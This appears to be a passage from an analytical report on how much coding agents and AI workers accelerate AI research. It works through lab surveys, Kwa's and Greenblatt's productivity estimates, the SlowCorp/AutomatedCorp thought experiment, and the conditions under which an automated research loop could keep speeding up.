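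Spending and running time measure the inputs to research, which can grow much faster than its results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but nobody at the company suggests that research went 50 times as fast.

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents.

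The agents' success also depends heavily on the type of task. The figures for answering questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
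| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

These rates can't replace f in Amdahl's law. An agent may do most of a task and still fail, or succeed at something of little value. People also spend time finding failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

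AI performs better on benchmarks than on real tasks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete at least half of its test tasks that take people 16 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents, using newer models, completed less than half of real tasks of two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, but much research work has neither. Forecasters who use benchmark trends to estimate how much research AI can do will therefore probably overestimate it.

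The most direct evidence on how far AI stretches a staff is a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization. The company asked what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their team's compute.

If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, adding agents is equivalent to multiplying the staff by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This multiplier is a parallel labour acceleration. At λ = 0.5, it is equivalent to people working √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast.

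That is surprisingly little for people who use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The respondents may have imagined falling back on weaker AI rather than none. If so, their answer understates the total benefit. Losing 40% of a team also means losing ideas and knowledge that are hard to replace. In another of OpenAI's surveys, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. That implies a larger benefit, at least for engineering work.

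### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the output

In the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, researchers who used to spend half their time coding become about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as productive when they have eight times as much code. Kwa then checked whether this result changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
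|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer hardly changes because the amount of code also depends on how researchers choose to spend their time. When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times the code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. At σ = 0, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code.

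A more realistic version separates routine code from code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa assumes that AI's speedup on the second kind is the cube root of its speedup on the first, so if routine coding becomes 22.6 times as fast, careful coding becomes 2.8 times as fast. With plausible shares of each, researchers' output rises to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its original level. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5 times.

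Kwa's range could be too high because AI can make code wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers' code was an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Correcting for the central estimate would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's range to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code.

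Low-value code is another problem. At METR, staff have used AI to build tools that nobody would have coded by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. The calculation allows for some of this, since it assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and they may write more code than is useful simply because coding with AI is fun.

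On the other hand, AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 in the simplest version would become 3.2. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own and that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Greenblatt's estimate for April 2026 was much lower. He thought AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering, both with low confidence. Some of the difference may reflect progress between April and the end of June, but changing two of Kwa's assumptions would be enough to remove it. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding and AI code were 1.83 times as wordy, the simplest version would give 4.4^0.3, or 1.56. Kwa's figure for coding time was 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. Anthropic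 could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI and how they spend it now.

### From faster labour to faster progress

Greenblatt converts faster labour into faster progress in two steps. He uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for algorithmic progress, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. If people work four times as fast with the same compute, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He then assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall progress becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

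The table applies his method to each estimate. The second column converts the speed-up into extra staff at λ = 0.5. The last column shows the results for exponents on labour of 0.3 and 0.7, which he also considers somewhat plausible.

| Estimate of how much faster people work | Equivalent staff | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall progress with other exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
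| OpenAI's survey on giving up staff: 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.15 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026: 1.55 times | 2.4 times | 1.27 times | 1.2 times | 1.09 to 1.24 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026: 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 1.66 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026: 4 times | 16 times | 2.15 times | 1.75 times | 1.3 to 2.1 |

Kwa calculates that people would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. By Greenblatt's formula, they would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress as a whole. The two figures measure different kinds of progress, since Kwa's leaves out the contribution of larger training runs.

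The second column can be used to compare AI help with hiring. Anthropic's total staff has been growing about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, hiring would take about 11 months to add as much labour as AI does in Greenblatt's estimate, and about 22 months in Kwa's. Research staff have probably grown more slowly, in which case hiring would take even longer to match the gains from AI.

The labour lost to a hiring freeze grows each year, though, so AI help has to keep growing to make up for it. At λ = 0.5, replacing 2.7-fold annual growth in staff requires the existing staff to work √2.7, or about 1.6, times as fast each year as the year before. Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 would make up for roughly the first year of a freeze.

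### Checking the estimates against faster benchmark gains

If AI help is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. METR's November 2026 study found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, AI may have caused 80% of the acceleration, although METR called this figure uncertain.

Running Greenblatt's conversion backwards from this result gives an illustrative estimate of how much AI sped up labour. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made overall progress 1.72 times as fast. Algorithmic progress must then have become 2.1 times as fast, and labour 3.8 times as fast, close to the 4 in Anthropic's survey. If AI caused only half of the increase, labour became 2.6 times as fast, close to Kwa's estimate.

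METR's study therefore supports the higher estimates only if AI caused most of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes that the cause was instead large-scale training for reasoning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted this training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that reasoning models seemed to drive an earlier acceleration across the field.

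Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour roughly doubled the pace. He concludes that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks but not a bottleneck that appears later. For example, in the CES formula with equal weights and fixed compute, ρ = −1 would allow at most a doubling, even with unlimited labour. But Anthropic's compute was also growing, which raises that limit.

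OpenAI's scores show a smaller change. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's own version. The OpenAI rate is 1.17 times as fast, though the two versions aren't strictly comparable. If AI help caused all of the difference, Greenblatt's formula implies that labour became about 1.5 times as fast.

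### What the fall in pretraining loss can show

A sharper acceleration appears in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

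None of the estimates of AI help comes close to explaining this. Under Greenblatt's formula, people would have to work about 35 times as fast for algorithms to improve 7.1 times as fast with the same compute. Even the factor of 4 in Anthropic's survey would make algorithms improve only 2.15 times as fast. The gap is even harder to explain because loss doesn't fall in proportion to algorithmic progress, and further reductions usually take ever larger improvements in algorithms or compute.

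Part of the explanation is that the earlier pace was unusually slow. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and then barely changed for almost three years. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for much of that time. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use much more compute within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI itself similarly gives automation only a smaller part of the credit.

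The loss figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from labour and how much from compute, because a model's loss depends on both its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. A company can lower its loss by using ten times the compute with its old methods, or by finding methods ten times as efficient and using the same compute. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know each model's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

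Even this wouldn't isolate the effect of labour, because researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms, and OpenAI's compute was growing while its agents improved. Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), so a bigger run can lower loss without any new research.

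Timing adds to the confusion because the data use models' release dates, and the ideas behind a model may be years older. Coding agents that became useful in 2026 could therefore have contributed little to a model released in March but more to one released in November. OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from the later stages of training, where much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 took place. Kaplan (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. So AI help could speed up work on reasoning or coding without lowering pretraining loss.

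A laboratory could separate some of these causes by training a model with its 2025 methods and its 2026 compute. The difference in loss between that model and its actual 2026 model would show how much the new methods added at that scale. To find out how much AI help contributed to those methods, the laboratory could give some research teams less access to agents but the same compute, and compare their discoveries with those of the other teams.

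## Checking the estimate by imagining slower and faster companies

Nobody has yet seen a laboratory where AI workers do all the research, so it is hard to guess how much faster it would be. It is easier to guess how much a laboratory would lose if its people had far less time to work. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, published in 2025, uses the easier guess to check the harder one by comparing three imaginary companies. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it, with Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project.

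### Three companies with the same total compute

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
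| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. About 300 of its people have long experience in AI, and most of the others are engineers a company can hire quickly by offering high pay.

AutomatedCorp represents the same company after 200,000 AI workers, each 50 times as fast as a person, have taken over the research. They do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The company has 10 million chips for that year, but the table spreads that compute over 50 years so that readers can picture the work at human speed. SlowCorp likewise represents a company whose people work at one-fiftieth the speed of NormalCorp's.

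The numbers for AutomatedCorp come from the *AI 2027* scenario, and Greenblatt's own estimates were similar. Only part of the factor of 50 comes from thinking speed. AI workers also gain a factor of three by working around the clock, coordinate better, and can hand easy tasks to weaker, faster models. Greenblatt assumes that their ideas are as varied as those of a human staff, which isn't true of today's models.

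### From SlowCorp's loss to AutomatedCorp's gain

Greenblatt starts by guessing that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. SlowCorp would therefore be at least ten times slower, even though it has just as much compute.

Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also multiplies working time by 50, and it increases the number and ability of staff. Unless companies' current amount of labour is special in some way, algorithmic progress should again speed up at least roughly tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times, which would let AutomatedCorp make a year of NormalCorp's algorithmic progress in about 18 days.

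Conversely, someone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve nearly as much as NormalCorp should expect little from automation. The thought experiment can show that two guesses are inconsistent, but not that either is right.

The two steps differ in staff size because crowding gets worse as a company grows. NormalCorp has only 5 times as many people as SlowCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp. Greenblatt chose these numbers so that both increases would be worth about the same. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, they multiply labour by:

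5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Multiplying by 50 for speed gives about 154 times the labour for the first step and 162 times for the second, not counting any difference in ability.

With these figures, the formula from Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which has an exponent of 0.55 on labour, implies that algorithmic progress becomes about 16 times as fast in each step. His alternative exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 give about 4.5 and 35 times. He trusts the formula less for changes of more than about 30-fold, and the changes here are much larger. The formula also can't be used to test the symmetry, because it assumes that labour is equally valuable in both directions.

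The speed-up would be nearly 100 if making every researcher as good as the best one speeds up progress sixfold, as in the survey that Forethought cites. Greenblatt's estimate of 20 would then be cautious. But it is at the top of the 2- to 20-fold range from Forethought's interviews, where the imagined AI workforce supplied about as much labour as AutomatedCorp's.

One commenter on the post accepted the model but thought a speed-up of 10 more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that even at an exponent of 0.4, which he called about the harshest he had heard of, 50 times the workers would be worth a fivefold increase in speed. Trammell's argument that there is a limit to useful parallel work is harsher still. If the extra 196,000 workers added nothing, only the 50-fold speed would remain, and the formula would give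 a speed-up of 8.6.

Jonathan Mann, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, also saw merit in the symmetry but expected diminishing returns, because discoveries often depend on new concepts that more people working in parallel can't find any faster. But AutomatedCorp's workers also have 50 times as long to think. The need for new concepts would limit them most if those concepts come from the results of slow experiments.

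### When a loss is larger than the matching gain

Greenblatt sees a possible flaw in his argument and explains it with a farming example. A farmer with 100 times less water would grow far less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land would hardly help. Similarly, if companies spend money on staff and chips until both are equally useful, NormalCorp is near a balance between them, SlowCorp is very short of labour, and AutomatedCorp has more labour than its chips can support.

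The CES formula shows how large the difference could be. This illustration gives labour and compute equal weights, holds compute fixed, uses the labour figures of 154 and 162, and leaves out ability.

| ρ | How many times slower SlowCorp is | How many times faster AutomatedCorp is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 12 | 13 |
| −0.155 | 20 | 8 |
| −0.4 | 37 | 4 |
| −1 | 78 | 2 |

As ρ falls, the loss at SlowCorp grows and the gain from automation shrinks. A very pessimistic guess about SlowCorp may mean that labour and compute are poor substitutes, which would make the gain small, so the guess is not evidence of a large gain.

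Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference, because researchers and chips both stayed useful while research compute grew enormously. He adds that companies can't buy much faster or better people at any price, so they can't have used spending to bring researchers' speed and ability into balance with compute.

In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a critic objected that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow in the same way. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model. A training run of about 10^25 operations would use perhaps a thousand times less compute, a loss he equates to slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress, but the company could then test its ideas near full size.

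The critic agreed that this strategy was plausible but doubted that experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 could have led to tool use or reasoning models. Another commenter guessed that companies usually test a new method with at least 1% of the final run's compute.

But AutomatedCorp's smaller models would be far better than GPT-2. Greenblatt assumes that by then, training a model about as capable as GPT-4 would take only 100 chips for a week, or about 5 × 10^22 operations. A run of 10^25 operations would use 200 times as much computation. He also assumes that AI workers would occupy a fifth of the company's chips, so the other 8 million could complete about 400 such runs a week. The strategy would still fail if the company needed much larger models and the methods that work at this size didn't work in them.

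### The slow aliens

Greenblatt defends the symmetry mainly by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. They have about as much compute as we do. For them, moving to their own AutomatedCorp would be much like our move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

An alien economist could argue that faster workers would add little because compute limits research. If we think SlowCorp would be far behind NormalCorp, we must reject this argument. Greenblatt concludes that we shouldn't accept the same argument about ourselves without evidence that returns to labour start to fall at about our level. General comparisons with other industries don't provide that evidence, since the aliens could make them too.

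But the aliens would have a clue that they were short of labour. If ρ were −1 in the CES illustration, a company with so little labour would gain less than 0.01% in output from 1% more compute, so it would have little reason to buy more chips. Real AI companies spend heavily on both chips and people, and some of their researchers wait for chips, so these companies can tell that they aren't in the aliens' position.

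This weakens the case for assuming symmetry, but it doesn't show that more labour would add little. In the illustration, 1% more compute adds about 0.5% to NormalCorp's output whether ρ is −0.155 or −1, so we can't infer which value is right from companies' current spending. The modestly negative ρ that best fits the evidence on compute would make AutomatedCorp about 8 times as fast as NormalCorp, before counting ability. That is less than half of Greenblatt's best guess but still a very large speed-up.

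Greenblatt accepts that someone might have a detailed understanding of AI research that points to a limit near today's level. For example, researchers might already be using their chips almost as well as possible. He doubts that anyone could be confident of this without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

### Making SlowCorp easier to imagine

SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500. One commenter pointed out that nobody would know how to use so many, because today's research methods developed alongside today's ratio of people to chips. If SlowCorp suddenly appeared in our world, it would struggle because it lacked suitable methods as well as labour. AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a corresponding advantage, because it would also have to change its methods, although it would have plenty of labour to do so.

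The fairer comparison is a SlowCorp from a world where labour had always been this scarce. The commenter imagined that its large training runs would finish in a day, that software would choose most experimental settings, and that reasoning models would have arrived a year or two earlier. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much. It is also hard to base an estimate on the slow aliens, because their methods would suit their speed and people have no experience of such a world.

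A week is also an awkwardly short time for human work because people need time to start a project and to switch between tasks. They may therefore get more done in one year than in 50 separate weeks. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute, or asking how long it would need to match NormalCorp. He notes that people may also get more done in 50 continuous years than in 50 separate years, but he expects the effect to be larger when comparing a week with a year.

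Many chips for a short time can't always replace fewer chips for a long time. SlowCorp, for example, couldn't complete an ordinary pretraining run in a week, even with 500 million chips. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this, but one commenter couldn't, and instead imagined every company having 200,000 chips for 50 years. SlowCorp's people would work one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's would work full-time for one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's would work nonstop. The commenter thought this SlowCorp would achieve a lot more than the original, though still much less than AutomatedCorp.

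This version removes the problem for SlowCorp but makes AutomatedCorp look too good. AutomatedCorp's workers could watch a five-year training run finish, whereas the real company would have only one calendar year. To a worker 50 times as fast as a person, an 84-hour experiment would seem to last 25 weeks. Greenblatt's alternative deals with this by giving all three companies 10 million chips. SlowCorp's chips run 50 times faster than normal, and AutomatedCorp's run 50 times slower.

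Another commenter preferred to think of AI labour as more people with more time to think between experiments. In this version, SlowCorp has fewer, more distracted people. The commenter expected steeply diminishing returns to thinking longer about an experiment, because researchers learn to choose experiments well mostly by running them. If so, giving NormalCorp more people and thinking time would help less than taking them away would hurt, since its people already have enough time for the most useful thinking.

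The steps in ability don't match exactly either. SlowCorp loses its best researchers but keeps the same median, while AutomatedCorp makes everyone as good as the best. If a few outstanding people produce most of the important ideas, losing them could hurt more than having thousands of them would help. For the steps to match, every researcher at SlowCorp would have to be worse by the gap between the median and the best, and every researcher at AutomatedCorp would have to be better by the same amount. AutomatedCorp's best workers would then be far beyond any human, and Greenblatt avoided this version because it is harder to imagine.

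### Making two guesses and comparing them

Most of these difficulties disappear if all three companies have the same 10 million chips for one calendar year and methods that suit their staff. The companies then differ only in the number, speed and ability of their workers. Writing down a guess of how much slower SlowCorp would be before thinking about automation helps keep opinions about a takeoff from influencing it. If NormalCorp would need five weeks to match SlowCorp's year, SlowCorp is about ten times slower.

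The next step is to guess how much faster AutomatedCorp would be than NormalCorp. Both guesses are rough, so 10 and 15 agree well enough. If the second is much smaller than the first, changing one feature of AutomatedCorp at a time can show why:

| Change to AutomatedCorp | Likely reason for the low guess if the change makes little difference | Likely reason if the change raises the guess a lot |
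|---|---|---|
| Only 4,000 workers, just as fast | Crowding: the other 196,000 add little | – |
| 100 times as many chips | – | Too little compute for experiments |
| The same total compute, but each run finishes 50 times sooner | – | Experiments take too long to run |

Suppose someone guesses that SlowCorp would be 10 times slower than NormalCorp, that AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast, and that AutomatedCorp would be much faster with more chips. With the same labour figures as before, the CES formula can reproduce both speed guesses if labour has a weight of about 26% and ρ is about −0.35. With these values, even unlimited labour could make research at most 2.4 times as fast.

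That would mean NormalCorp's 4,000 people already achieve more than 40% of what any number of workers, at any speed, could achieve with the same chips. A reader who doubts this would need to lower the guess for SlowCorp's loss or raise the one for AutomatedCorp's gain. Keeping both guesses requires a reason why research happens to be so close to its limit at the speed of human thought.

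## Judging whether progress can keep speeding up without new people

Replacing a laboratory's staff with AI workers might make its research ten times as fast, but progress could then stay at that pace, or slow as ideas get harder to find. Progress can keep speeding up only if each improvement in algorithms makes the next one come sooner, without new people or chips. That depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible.

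### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to a product of three numbers:

returns to research × research gain × capability gain > 1

The capability gain is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve but training compute stays fixed. The research gain is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable but the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Returns to research, the ratio λ/β in the Jones equation, are how much further the extra effort improves algorithms, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Each is the percentage response to a 1% change. If the product of the three is 1, the extra effort just makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and algorithms keep improving at a constant rate. That rate rises if the product is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

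Cunningham and colleagues set returns to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure the capability gain with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect. This is a capability gain of 6.5 in their units, so the research gain has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

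Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller than the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

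Even 9% is probably too high as an average, because the survey answers were likely overestimates and research also needs chips. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5 instead of 4, the figure would be 6%. (The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the scores and the productivity gain don't match exactly.)

But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point rose along the way. If, for example, the first eight points made researchers only 1.3 times as productive, the last eight would have to add about 15% each to reach a factor of 4, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so their view isn't independent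 support.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is very uncertain. In the table, research effort triples every year, and only how fast algorithms improve varies.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

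In the last row, which uses Anson Ho's best guess, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. It also depends on better algorithms and more compute having the same effect on capability, which may not be true if some algorithms help mainly in large training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the research gain. A more capable AI worker can do the work of several weaker ones, and research from 2023 implies that one ECI point has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI workers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running them. At 30% per point, and with returns to research of 1, that share would have to exceed half to meet the condition. At 15%, even spending the whole budget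 on AI workers would fall slightly short. However, the 2023 estimates come from older models and combine two studies that used different tasks. They may also understate the value of capability in research, where weaker models cannot solve some problems no matter how many copies a company runs.

### Why an acceleration might not last

Meeting the condition today wouldn't guarantee meeting it next year. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that stall. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only one of two processes that each use half of the compute, total compute use can't fall by more than half. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become only twice as efficient.

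AI will probably help most where results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster on existing chips. It may help less with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test. If so, a burst of faster progress would continue only if AI also began to speed up work on those designs.

Data could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research partly works this way, since agents can change a training method and measure the result. The loop might therefore speed up AI research while progress in other fields, such as biology, remained limited by slow laboratory experiments.

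### How many researchers AI could replace

Once AI workers can do all of the research, the condition for progress to speed up becomes simpler. If algorithms become 1% more efficient to run, the same chips can run 1% more AI workers. The research gain and the capability gain then multiply to 1, so returns to research, r, only need to be above 1.

The AI workforce could number in the millions from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI's compute for running models is enough to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

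This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much compute to run as today's models, although it might need to think much longer about each problem. It also assumes that all of the compute goes to research, but much of it is now used to serve customers. If 90% still went to customers, the central estimate would fall to 2 million.

Crowding reduces the effect further. If 20 million AI workers replaced 2,000 human researchers and worked at the same speed, there would be ten thousand times as many workers. At λ = 0.5, they would supply 100 times the labour, and the full range of estimates gives about 30 to 300 times. That is still far more than any laboratory could gain by hiring, but it is a one-time increase, and r determines whether the pace keeps rising afterwards.

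### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared how fast algorithms improved in each field with how fast the number of published papers grew, using papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. All three are above 1, which would mean that a fully automated loop speeds up.

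The 90% intervals are much less conclusive. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress in those fields could also fade.

The number of papers in a field is a poor measure of the research effort behind its progress. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only papers on language models misses this effort, while counting all computer vision papers would include a lot of unrelated work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not a measurement for each year.

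They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since 2022. Their growth rates for staff and compute, also used in the hiring-freeze calculation, imply that research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing their rate for algorithms, 1.1, by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Including academic research would raise r, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

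Neither method shows what would happen if compute stopped growing. The true value of r would be lower if past gains depended partly on larger training runs. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, r would also fall to a third of its value, so even the top of the interval for language models would be barely above 1.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why estimates of r could be too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss improvements in later training and in the software tools around a model. More capable AI workers could also be worth more than a larger number of ordinary ones, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

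### How quickly progress could become ten times faster

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast a fully automated loop would accelerate if nothing else limited it. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If the number of AI workers rises in proportion to A, the quality of algorithms, the Jones equation becomes:

(dA/dt) / A = c · A^(λ−β) = c · A^0.39

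Here c is a constant. Each doubling of A makes the growth rate 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as high, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The rate rises tenfold after A doubles about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of algorithmic progress, and all 8.5 take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

For other values of λ and β, progress becomes ten times faster after 0.9 × 4.5 / (1 − 2^(β−λ)) months. If algorithmic efficiency initially triples every year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, and progress becomes ten times faster after 29 months.

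The value of λ matters even more. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their effect by 2.6, the opposite of crowding. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is about right. If λ is lowered to 0.5 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.36 and progress takes 44 months to become ten times faster. So if r is above 1, a loop would speed up, but not necessarily within months.

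The slower version would also require much more improvement in algorithms. In the 17-month calculation, algorithms become about 370 times better, which is less than the 700-fold gain since 2019 in how efficiently a model like GPT-2 can be trained. In the 44-month version, they become about 14 million times better. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible, and r must drop below 1 once algorithms approach their physical limits.

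Both versions leave out the immediate jump in speed when millions of AI workers join the research, which would make the tenfold point come sooner. They also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments, which would delay or prevent it.

The 17-month calculation also leads to an impossible result. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months, and algorithms would then be infinitely good. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down before that point, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. These limits could slow the loop long before progress became absurdly fast.

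### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Trammell's limit on useful parallel work could stop a fully automated loop from speeding up even if r is above 1. The Jones equation has no such limit, so under it enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. Trammell calls whatever raises the limit "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project. Another would be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once.

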